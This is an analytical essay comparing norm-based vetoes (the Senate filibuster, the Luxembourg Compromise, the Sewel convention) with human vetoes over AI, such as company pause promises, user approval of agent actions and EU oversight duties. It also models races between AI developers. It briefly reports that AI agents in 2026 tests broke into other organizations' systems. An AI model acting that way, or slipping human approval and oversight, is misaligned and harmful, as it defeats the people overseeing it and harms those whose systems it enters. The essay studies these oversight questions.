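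Gould recommends codifying norms that work as precise rules and avoiding those that work as open-ended standards. The norm that presidents publish their tax returns is a rule, because anyone can tell whether a president has obeyed it. The 2005 promise to filibuster only in "extraordinary circumstances" was a standard, and writing it into the Senate's rules would have moved the argument to what the phrase meant. Gould thinks a Senate rule on when Supreme Court nominees must get a hearing could have settled the Merrick Garland dispute. A determined majority could have broken or repealed the rule, but some senators willing to breach a norm might have hesitated to break a rule.

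That hope looks optimistic given the Senate's record. The 60-vote threshold was already a precise written rule when majorities of 52 senators changed its effect in 2013 and 2017. Gould acknowledges that a simple majority can do this, and that courts almost never review Congress's internal rules. A statute would probably add little, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedure. A constitutional amendment would bind the Senate, but Gould sees no prospect of one for any norm in the foreseeable future. Codification therefore offers the most protection when someone outside the majority can enforce the text, and no one outside the majority can enforce the Senate's vetoes.

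### Changes that take effect after the next election

A rule change is less attractive to legislators who do not know whom it will benefit. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment applies this idea to congressional pay by delaying any raise until after the next House election. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Delaying a rule change creates a partial veil, because the current majority may have lost power by the time the change takes effect.

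The model of two parties taking turns in power shows how much this could help. Suppose a vote to abolish the veto takes effect one period later. The majority no longer collects its gain, g, in the present period, so abolition is worth V − g to it instead of V. It keeps the veto if that value is 0 or less, which simplifies to:

q[L + (1 − 2d)g] ≥ (1 − d)g

As before, q is the turnover probability, L is the minority's loss in each period, and d is the discount factor. The table uses the earlier values of g = 1 and d = 0.9.

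| L | Lowest q that preserves the veto, immediate abolition | Lowest q that preserves the veto, delayed abolition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: even certain turnover is not enough | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The first row, where gain and loss are equal, matters most for judges. With a delay, the majority holds back if it thinks it is at least as likely to lose the next election as to win it.

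For example, in December 2026 Lee proposed ending the filibuster while Republicans still held the majority. If the change could have taken effect only in January, the same vote would have helped only the Democrats.

The delay is a weak safeguard because a Senate majority could abolish it by the same kind of vote it uses to abolish the veto. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment avoids this problem because its delay is part of the Constitution. A delay also does little when the majority is confident of winning again. Gould does allow that, in an unusual case, a party in power may bind itself because it greatly fears what its opponents will do later. Such a party might accept a delay, but it would still need to put the rule somewhere its opponents could not easily change it.

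### Neutral referees

A neutral referee could prevent some of the misreadings that lead two well-meaning parties to punish each other. The referee would decide whether a move had broken their unwritten understanding, so neither side would have to rely on its own judgment. This works only if the losing side cannot easily ignore or replace the referee.

Gould notes that majority parties can overrule, ignore or remove the parliamentarians of either chamber of Congress, and thinks this affects the advice parliamentarians give. The Senate Parliamentarian can still help when the parties honestly disagree about what a rule means and both want an answer they can accept. But the office interprets written rules and precedents, so it has no authority over what senators informally expect of one another.

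### Anti-hardball

Truces and pledges leave a dangerous power in place and rely on politicians not to use it, whereas David Pozen proposes removing the power. *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* (Pozen 2019) defines anti-hardball as measures that make constitutional hardball less likely on either side. His main example is gerrymandering, where an independent commission would take the power to draw districts away from both parties. Most other democracies use such commissions. Pozen suspects that most politically engaged people would choose one if they had to design the system without knowing which party controlled the legislature.

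Pozen applies the same idea to the Supreme Court. A president would appoint a new justice every two years, and each would move to a senior role after 18 years. No party would gain from the timing of a death or retirement, and he thinks the system would last because it would be popular and hard to undo. But the system would do less to limit the Senate's veto, because a hostile majority could still refuse to confirm anyone.

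One objection to anti-hardball is that a party must first win power and then give up an advantage. Pozen accepts this and concludes that anti-hardball may need hardball, or a credible threat of it. When he wrote, Republicans held the presidency and the Senate and had little reason to change how the country chose justices. But if Democrats seemed ready to win power and add seats to the Court, Republicans might prefer the 18-year plan. Pozen adds that the threat would lose some of its force if Democrats admitted it was only a bargaining tactic.

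Such a threat can also backfire by giving the other party a reason to act first instead of negotiating. That party may also not see the reform as neutral. Pozen supports laws to make voting easier and concedes that most would help Democrats, at least for a while. He expects Republicans to use every available tactic to block them, so Democrats might have to abolish the legislative filibuster to pass these laws. A reform passed that way would look much like ordinary hardball to its opponents.

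Ballot initiatives avoid part of the problem because voters can impose a commission that legislators would never choose. The Supreme Court upheld the use of initiatives for congressional districts in 2015, though Pozen notes that they help most in the 18 states where voters can amend the state constitution without the legislature or governor. But a commission restrains only one state. In 2025, after Texas Republicans redrew their districts in the middle of the decade, California voters temporarily replaced their commission's congressional map with one drawn by the Democratic legislature. Keeping the commission's map would have put Democrats at a disadvantage because Texas Republicans had not accepted a similar restraint. A federal law could bind every state, but under current rules it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

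### The Luxembourg Compromise

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, also had an unwritten veto. Under its founding treaty, the Council of Ministers, in which each national government had a seat, could decide many questions by majority vote. In 1965 France began boycotting the Council, partly to stop majority voting from spreading to new areas. Meeting in Luxembourg on January 28 and 29, 1966, the six member governments agreed that when a country's very important interests were at stake, they would try to find a solution everyone could accept. France insisted that discussion must then continue until all agreed. The governments recorded that they disagreed about what should happen if they could not find such a solution.

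The settlement did not change the treaty, so a majority could still lawfully outvote a country, but in practice governments treated the settlement as giving each country a veto. According to a government answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of the British Parliament, Britain objected in July 1978 that two fisheries agreements affected its fundamental national interest, and the German minister in the chair did not press for a vote. A speaker in Hansard (1982) recalled that governments had settled farm prices unanimously every year since 1966.

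Each government decided for itself when an interest was important enough to justify a veto. This suited the holder of the veto but encouraged its wider use. *Voting and vetoing*, an article in the British trade magazine Commercial Motor, observed that in transport policy governments had clearly not reserved the veto for vital interests.

In 1982 Britain used its veto over farm prices as leverage in a dispute about its payments to the Community budget. It had accepted much of that year's price package but withheld final agreement until the other members settled the budget dispute. After months of negotiation, the agriculture ministers met on May 17 and 18, and the Belgian chairman decided to hold a vote, with the support of the European Commission, the Community's executive. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *1982 May 17* archive list summarizes a message in which Margaret Thatcher, the British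 prime minister, objected to the plan and told President François Mitterrand of France that she did not believe he meant to destroy the compromise. Seven of the ten members voted the package through. Denmark and Greece joined Britain in protest.

Peter Walker, Britain's agriculture minister, told the House of Commons the next day that the seven had violated an accepted convention, but he conceded that they had passed the measures legally (Hansard). The vote closely fits the definition of constitutional hardball. Some of the seven said a country could invoke the compromise only over the subject under discussion, and Britain's real complaint was about the budget. Walker answered that all ten governments had agreed to settle the two questions in parallel. Both arguments had some merit, and nobody had the authority to decide between them.

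The narrow reading let the majority override Britain while keeping the veto for themselves. Germany and Italy voted with the majority, although they had proposed giving the compromise a firmer place in the Community's arrangements. Roy Jenkins, a former president of the European Commission, denied that the compromise was still intact. He thought it had slowed the Community down, but insisted that it must apply "either to everybody or to nobody".

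Britain had no proportionate way to respond. The Christian Science Monitor's *EC's new policy on food prices sets British teeth on edge* reported talk of a boycott. Some members of Parliament wanted to withhold money from the Community, but Walker refused to promise that. In June a speaker in the House of Lords said the alternatives were to accept such votes or leave the Community (Hansard). A Senate minority can hope to win the next election and use the new rule itself, whereas an outvoted government had to wait for a question on which most of the others happened to agree with it.

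The veto survived the 1982 vote for a time. In 1985 Germany, one of the seven, invoked its vital interests to block a cut in grain prices. Treaties then extended majority voting, starting with the Single European Act of 1987, and governments came to treat votes as normal. Appeals to the compromise became rare, although nobody had formally abolished it.

### The Sewel convention

The *Scotland Act 1998* gave a new Scottish Parliament the power to make laws on many subjects, known as devolved matters. The UK Parliament at Westminster kept its power to legislate for Scotland. In July 1998 Lord Sewel, a government minister, said he expected a convention under which Westminster would "not normally" legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. Officials later extended the practice to bills that change the powers of the Scottish Parliament or Scottish ministers, as the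 legal scholar Chris McCorkindale explains in a briefing.

Seeking consent is now a regular procedure. When a UK bill affects devolved matters, the Scottish Government usually lodges a memorandum within two weeks, according to *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) by SPICe, the Scottish Parliament's research service. The Scottish Parliament can then vote to give or refuse consent. Before 2018, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had together withheld consent only nine times, according to a study quoted by SPICe (2024).

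In 2016 Westminster codified the convention by adding a section to the Scotland Act recognizing that Parliament "will not normally" legislate on devolved matters without consent. In January 2017, in the *Miller* case about how Britain could begin to leave the European Union, the Supreme Court held that Parliament had recognized a political convention without turning it into a legal rule, so courts could not enforce it. Gould's distinction between rules and standards helps explain why codification added so little. "Normally" is a standard, and after *Miller* courts would not decide which circumstances counted as normal.

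Westminster soon tested how far the exception went by passing the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 without Scottish consent, and it later did the same with several other Acts. *The Governance of the Union*, a 2024 report by a House of Lords committee, shows that the two governments disagree about how many Acts have passed without consent.

| Acts passed without Scottish consent, 2018–2023 | Number |
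|---|---|
| On both governments' lists, including the UK Internal Market Act 2020 | 9 |
| On the Scottish Government's list only: Elections Act 2022, Nationality and Borders Act 2022, Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 | 3 |
| On the UK Government's list only: Procurement Act 2023 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement is about which bills need consent. The UK Government removed what it understood to be the devolved provisions from its elections bill and concluded that it no longer needed consent, but the Scottish Government disagreed. The committee thought devolved governments had taken a broader view of their powers since Britain left the European Union. In practice, Westminster can avoid a refusal by calling the circumstances abnormal or by deciding that the convention does not apply.

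UK ministers argued that these cases were rare and that "not normally does not mean never". One put the total at ten out of more than 200 occasions since devolution began. The larger figure includes many years of routine consent, so the ratio is a poor guide to recent practice. In a count of 81 bills that SPICe published in 2024, the Scottish Parliament gave full consent to 62, partial consent to six and none to 13. A simple percentage also gives a minor bill the same weight as the Internal Market Act. In *Devolution since the Brexit Referendum*, the Scottish Government complains that Westminster has reduced the Scottish Parliament's effective powers without its agreement.

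Leaving the European Union explains much of the change. It returned many powers to the UK at once, some in devolved areas, and set governments with opposite aims against each other. Because this happened soon after *Miller*, nobody can tell how much the ruling mattered. But later overrides went beyond that dispute. One example is the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, which is on both lists.

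Yet the convention still affects legislation. UK ministers amended a 2022 health bill to meet Scottish and Welsh objections, and both governments then recommended consent. On June 23, 2026, after talks between ministers, the Scottish Parliament consented to a bill to nationalize the steel industry (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to strengthen the convention through a memorandum with the devolved governments. It hoped for agreement by the end of 2025 but was still negotiating in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Sewel Convention* (2026)). The Welsh Government supports the talks but wants a safeguard in statute, because a memorandum would again depend on goodwill.

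### How the vetoes lost force

The two vetoes lost force in different ways. In 1982 a majority openly overrode the Luxembourg veto when Britain invoked it. The veto later fell out of use gradually, so its end is hard to date and its defenders had no single decision to oppose. The Sewel convention has weakened mainly through exceptions. The Scottish Parliament still votes, and its consent still matters in routine cases, but a refusal carries least weight when Westminster most wants the law.

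These processes can overlap. The majority justified the 1982 override with an exception, and a veto that has failed once may be less worth invoking again. But Germany's success in 1985 shows that one override need not destroy a veto, and the steel bill shows that repeated overrides need not either. A majority that overrides one objection can still respect the next. In the Senate, by contrast, the votes of 2013 and 2017 each set a precedent that ended a veto for everyone at once, so later majorities could act without facing it.

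Both vetoes worked for well over a decade before a serious failure. Each failed when most of the others badly wanted a decision and rejected the holder's reasons for opposing it. Two cases cannot establish a typical lifespan, and these two are well known partly because they failed.

The Luxembourg veto and the Sewel convention raise a doubt about reciprocity, the expectation that those who override a veto may later need it themselves. Members of the European Community had good reason to expect this, because each could be outvoted. Westminster has much less reason, since no election can put it in the Scottish Parliament's position. If reciprocity were the main protection, the Luxembourg veto should have proved more durable than Sewel, yet governments stopped using it while Sewel remains part of ordinary lawmaking. One possible reason is that the Scottish Parliament's refusals rarely stop a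 law that Westminster is determined to pass, so Westminster loses little by continuing to ask for consent.

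## Human vetoes over AI that rest on voluntary restraint

Some human powers to stop AI systems depend on restraint as much as the Senate's vetoes do. A norm-based human veto is a power to stop an AI system or its deployment that rests on custom or promise, not on enforceable law or technical means. One example is a company's promise to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous. Another is the custom of asking a person to approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks, for example by running commands on a computer, instead of only answering questions.

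The main powers that existed in late 2026 differ in what supports them and in who can take them away.

| Power | What it rests on | Who can use it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the training or release of a model | A company's promise | The company's executives | The company's board |
| Approving an agent's actions | Custom and software settings | The user | The user, by letting the agent act without asking |
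| Refusing to supply AI for certain uses | Company policy and contracts | The supplier | The supplier, perhaps under pressure from a customer |
| Keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands | A statement by national leaders | Each country's leaders | Either government |
| Overriding or stopping a high-risk system in the European Union | Law, once the duty applies | People chosen by the organization using the system | EU legislators |
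| Switching off a model | Control of the computers that run it | Whoever operates those computers | Anyone who obtains a copy and runs it elsewhere |

The power to switch off an AI model can rest on both control of the hardware and a promise. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off whether or not it has promised to. The promise gives outsiders more reason to expect that the company will do so if the model becomes dangerous. If the company withdraws the promise, it can still switch the model off, but outsiders have less reason to expect it to.

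Technical control can also fail. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, the developer cannot switch off the copies.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a safety framework, and 11 others later adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

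The promise was more detailed by May 2025, when Anthropic adopted version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company set capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability, such as knowing enough to help people make biological weapons. A model that reached a threshold needed stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed the stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

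For a model already in use, Anthropic could adopt temporary measures that gave equal protection. If it had none, it would withdraw the model, and if the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights. The company expected such steps to be rare. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

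A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger depends on what several developers do, so if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. It had not yet seen this happen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

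Anthropic did promise to keep or improve its existing safeguards. It also promised to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table compares what the company promised to do under each version if it lacked the safeguards such a model needed.

| Competition | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
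|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay until there is a strong case that the model is safe, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safety measures | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay until Anthropic's measures are at least as good as theirs |
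| Rivals are close, and at least one lacks strong safety measures | Pause training, unless Anthropic decides to lower its requirements | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's usual situation is probably close competition with at least one careless rival. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in November 2026 that American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others' safety measures. Anthropic also conceded that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

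Critics objected to the change as well as to the new terms. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future cooperation harder between companies and with governments. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before acting on it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the shift from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

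The footnote in version 2.2 shows that the older promise was not unconditional, but the commenter is right about the size of the change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause unless it decided that a rival's conduct justified an exception, which it would have to explain. Version 3.0 allows it to continue unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that all its rivals are careful.

The promise to pause had lasted about two years and five months. To change it, Anthropic's board had to approve a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, but no regulator or rival had to agree. Anthropic (2026) called the policy "voluntary" when it announced the new version.

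Later versions allowed more caution but did not restore the old duty. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments did not cover. A promise to consider pausing is hard to break, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has considered it.

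The trust gained some power of its own. Since version 3.0, both the board and the trust must approve Anthropic's report on its models' risks if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals already pose. Since April, the trust has also approved the choice of outside reviewers and been able to request a review. In a companion post, thezvi counted these approval requirements among the most important commitments, but noted that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, so everything depended on trust in the company. The trust's approval is a real check while the rule lasts, but the policy only requires the board to consult the trust before changing that rule.

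### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reserved a similar freedom when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The framework is its main policy on severe risks from its models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

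- It would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and go ahead only if it did not.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has made an announcement, but they must mostly rely on its judgment for the other conditions. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, one more may add little danger, so several companies could each pass the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's release creates a 10 percent chance of disaster and each further release adds one percentage point. Four more companies could each call their contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to 14 percent.

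OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released a system. Anthropic's footnote also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold, so it allowed a kind of pre-emption. It is much easier to be wrong about a competitor's unfinished model than about a public release.

### The pauses of 2026

Despite these exceptions, both companies paused some of their work between July and September 2026, after AI agents in tests had broken into other organizations' systems. On November 30 Anthropic announced further delays. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted them and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

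Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. After training a new model, the company planned to wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human intervention. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

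Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. The company was also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety projects.

In early December the training delay was still in force, and Amodei had said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic therefore decides when to end the delay, as it decided when to start it. The company had continued to release models in the months before the announcement, including updates to its most advanced ones.

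Amodei considered six weeks substantial because competitors were so close, and he described the delayed launches as costly. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, so this is weak evidence that restraint benefits a company financially, but it does count against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

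These pauses show that executives will sometimes use their power to stop, but not that a promise made them do it, since Anthropic had already said it was free to pause at any time. Amodei rejected a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wrote that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would also make that judgment itself.

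### Promises between rivals

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

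Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to give the evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so they could check whether the company followed its stated practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The evaluators' job is to verify, assess and report, so they have no veto themselves, but they could make other vetoes more reliable. An evaluator inside a rival company could provide the neutral judgment that the Senate's truces lacked.

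Anthropic has already allowed one such review, inviting researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this finding even though it was unflattering to a company calling for a slower pace. But either company can end its evaluators' access, and if one did, the other would have a reason to do the same.

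An agreement on pace would be harder to reach. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination raises legal problems and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Elon Musk, who endorsed the call to slow down, doubted that research would slow but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outsiders could more easily check a promise to withhold releases, because they can see when a company releases a product. Such a promise would do less about dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model helping to build its successor.

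The US government has also sought voluntary promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Donald Trump to police themselves. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Scripps News noted that Amodei's proposals in November went further. He called for mandatory testing, and for risk assessments that also covered models companies use only internally.

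In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections. Biden left office two months later, and it does not legally bind his successors.

Either government could abandon this restraint without telling the other. But each has selfish reasons to keep it, because a machine that launched weapons by mistake would endanger its own country. A company that skips a safety check, by contrast, may gain customers at once while much of the risk falls on other people.

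### Approving what agents do

Most people who can stop an AI system do so by refusing it permission, as when a programmer's AI agent asks before it changes a file or runs a command. The programmer can also change a setting so that the agent acts without asking.

Anthropic published data in early 2026 on how people used Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often.

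The two findings together suggest that many users had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Approving every step gives a person the chance to prevent a mistake, but people who see dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. Watching the work and interrupting takes less effort, and a person who knows the agent well may be better at it. But some actions will then happen before anyone can object, which matters most when they are hard to undo.

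The data compare people with different amounts of experience, so they do not prove that experience made anyone more permissive. People who trusted the agent from the start may have used it more. The data also come from the company that sells the product, and they cover programming, where a person can often test or reverse a change.

If people give up step-by-step approval, they will probably do it one user at a time. The custom would then decompose, in Chafetz and Pozen's sense, with no single moment at which anyone could object. An employer could slow the process by locking the approval setting for everyone, which would turn the custom into a technical control, although the employer could reverse it.

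### A supplier's veto under pressure

A company can also refuse to let customers use its models for certain purposes. Anthropic's policies barred the use of its tools for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. On February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of its scaling policy took effect, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax those restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

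This directly challenged a supplier's veto. The Defense Department could not rewrite Anthropic's policies, but the government could make keeping them expensive. Anthropic kept its restrictions and risked losing the government as a customer.

The dispute also shows that one supplier can prevent little alone. Anthropic can refuse to provide its models for a use, but the department can look for another company that will provide theirs. The veto stops the use only if other capable suppliers also refuse or the department has no good substitute.

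Supporters of giving suppliers this power can argue that a company should not have to help with surveillance or killing that it considers wrong. The government can answer that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. People who want more human control over AI could take either side, because humans would make the decision in both cases.

### What the law adds

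Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Most of the vetoes described so far depend on willingness. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, is an example of a requirement.

The Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide whom to hire or who can get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output and to stop the system with a button or similar means. An organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

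The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Pressure can therefore weaken a legal veto too, before anyone has used it. But the EU had to change the law in public, whereas Anthropic's board could change the company's promise on its own. Once the duties apply, a company that ignores them will risk a fine.

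The Act's oversight duty mainly covers how a system is used in a particular setting. It lets a recruiter reject a program's ranking of job applicants, but not stop a company from training a more powerful model.

American law has not filled this gap. GovAI notes that laws in California and New York built on company frameworks, so voluntary promises did influence legislation. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes those state measures as transparency bills, which mainly set what companies must disclose.

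OpenAI and Anthropic separate their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic covers California's requirements in a separate document from its scaling policy. Readers therefore have to check which document contains a particular safeguard to know whether the company must keep it.

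In June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency that could block a model or remove it from use if it posed an unacceptable risk. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. He has also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to develop more powerful ones, compared with the 14 days Anthropic planned to try. Both measures were still proposals in early December 2026. If enacted, they would let someone outside a company stop its work, and the company's board could not remove that power.

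## Whether restraint toward a human veto would last

Most human vetoes over AI depend on restraint unless an outside body can stop a company's work. Rival developers, or rival states, can each stop requiring human approval in order to move faster, and each can retaliate if the other does, much like the Senate's parties. But the Senate's parties take turns in power, while people and AI systems, or institutions that such systems largely run, may never do so, and people may therefore have no way to retaliate.

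### Gain and loss in a race between developers

Like a Senate majority, a developer has to weigh a gain now against a later loss. It can work faster if it stops waiting for human approval, but it loses if its rivals then do the same or if the faster work ends in a disaster that hurts it too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

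Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With n teams, each then chooses

s = µ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Enmity and extra rivals therefore make teams less careful. A larger µ makes them more careful, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
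|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Because this race happens only once, a team that cuts safety doesn't risk retaliation, and the danger of its own AI is the only deterrent.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated careful development as a problem of cooperation between companies. In their account, a company should be careful if

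p·w + (1 − p)·x > p·y + (1 − p)·z

Here p is the chance that the company's rival is careful too. The company gets w if both are careful, x if it alone is careful, y if only the rival is careful, and z if neither is. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the company always does better by being careless. But if later retaliation cuts y from 5 to 2, it does better by being careful whenever p is above one-half.

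Retaliation is possible only if the two sides will face each other again. Senators can be confident that there will be another Congress in two years. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make the race to develop AI more like a one-time game, and a developer that expects a brief lead to settle the race has less reason to hold back.

Newer models also suggest that rivals may race against their own interests. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms shift resources from safety to speed when the same total is divided among more of them. Tan's *The Suicide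 Region* uses a model of pre-emption to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Pre-emption in the Senate follows a similar logic.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence too. It uses a game in which two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more points in that round but adds to a player's risk of losing everything at the end. If both players always choose safe development, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss, so they do worse once the risk passes about 13 percent. Falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices. A company's board faces different pressures from a player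 in a game, but the result supports the worry that a developer in second place will be the first to stop requiring human approval.

### Detection and retaliation

A Senate majority abolishes a veto in public, but a developer can stop asking for human approval without anyone outside the company noticing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's.

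If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, at least one would do better to slow down, even against a rival that always races. In between, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is small, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

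A firm may also be able to hide its progress until it releases a model. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, the firm has built a lead that it can keep. The table shows the longest detection delay at which mutual restraint can still last. It uses the paper's formulas and the same example's values, but keeps the risk constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

| Disaster risk per unit of time | Longest delay that still allows restraint |
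|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: both race even if each sees the other's progress at once |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The units are arbitrary, but raising the risk by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the tolerable delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that admitting outside evaluators to each company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, could shorten or eliminate the delay.

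This seems to conflict with the 2013 race model, in which teams that know more about each other's capabilities often take more risks. But teams in that model can't retaliate. When they can, learning that a rival has broken a promise lets them respond, though learning that the rival is close still gives them a reason to cut corners. Evaluators could therefore do the most good by reporting whether a company keeps its promises without revealing how advanced its models are. This would be easier for a promise to keep requiring human approval than for one about the pace of progress, which evaluators can check only by measuring progress.

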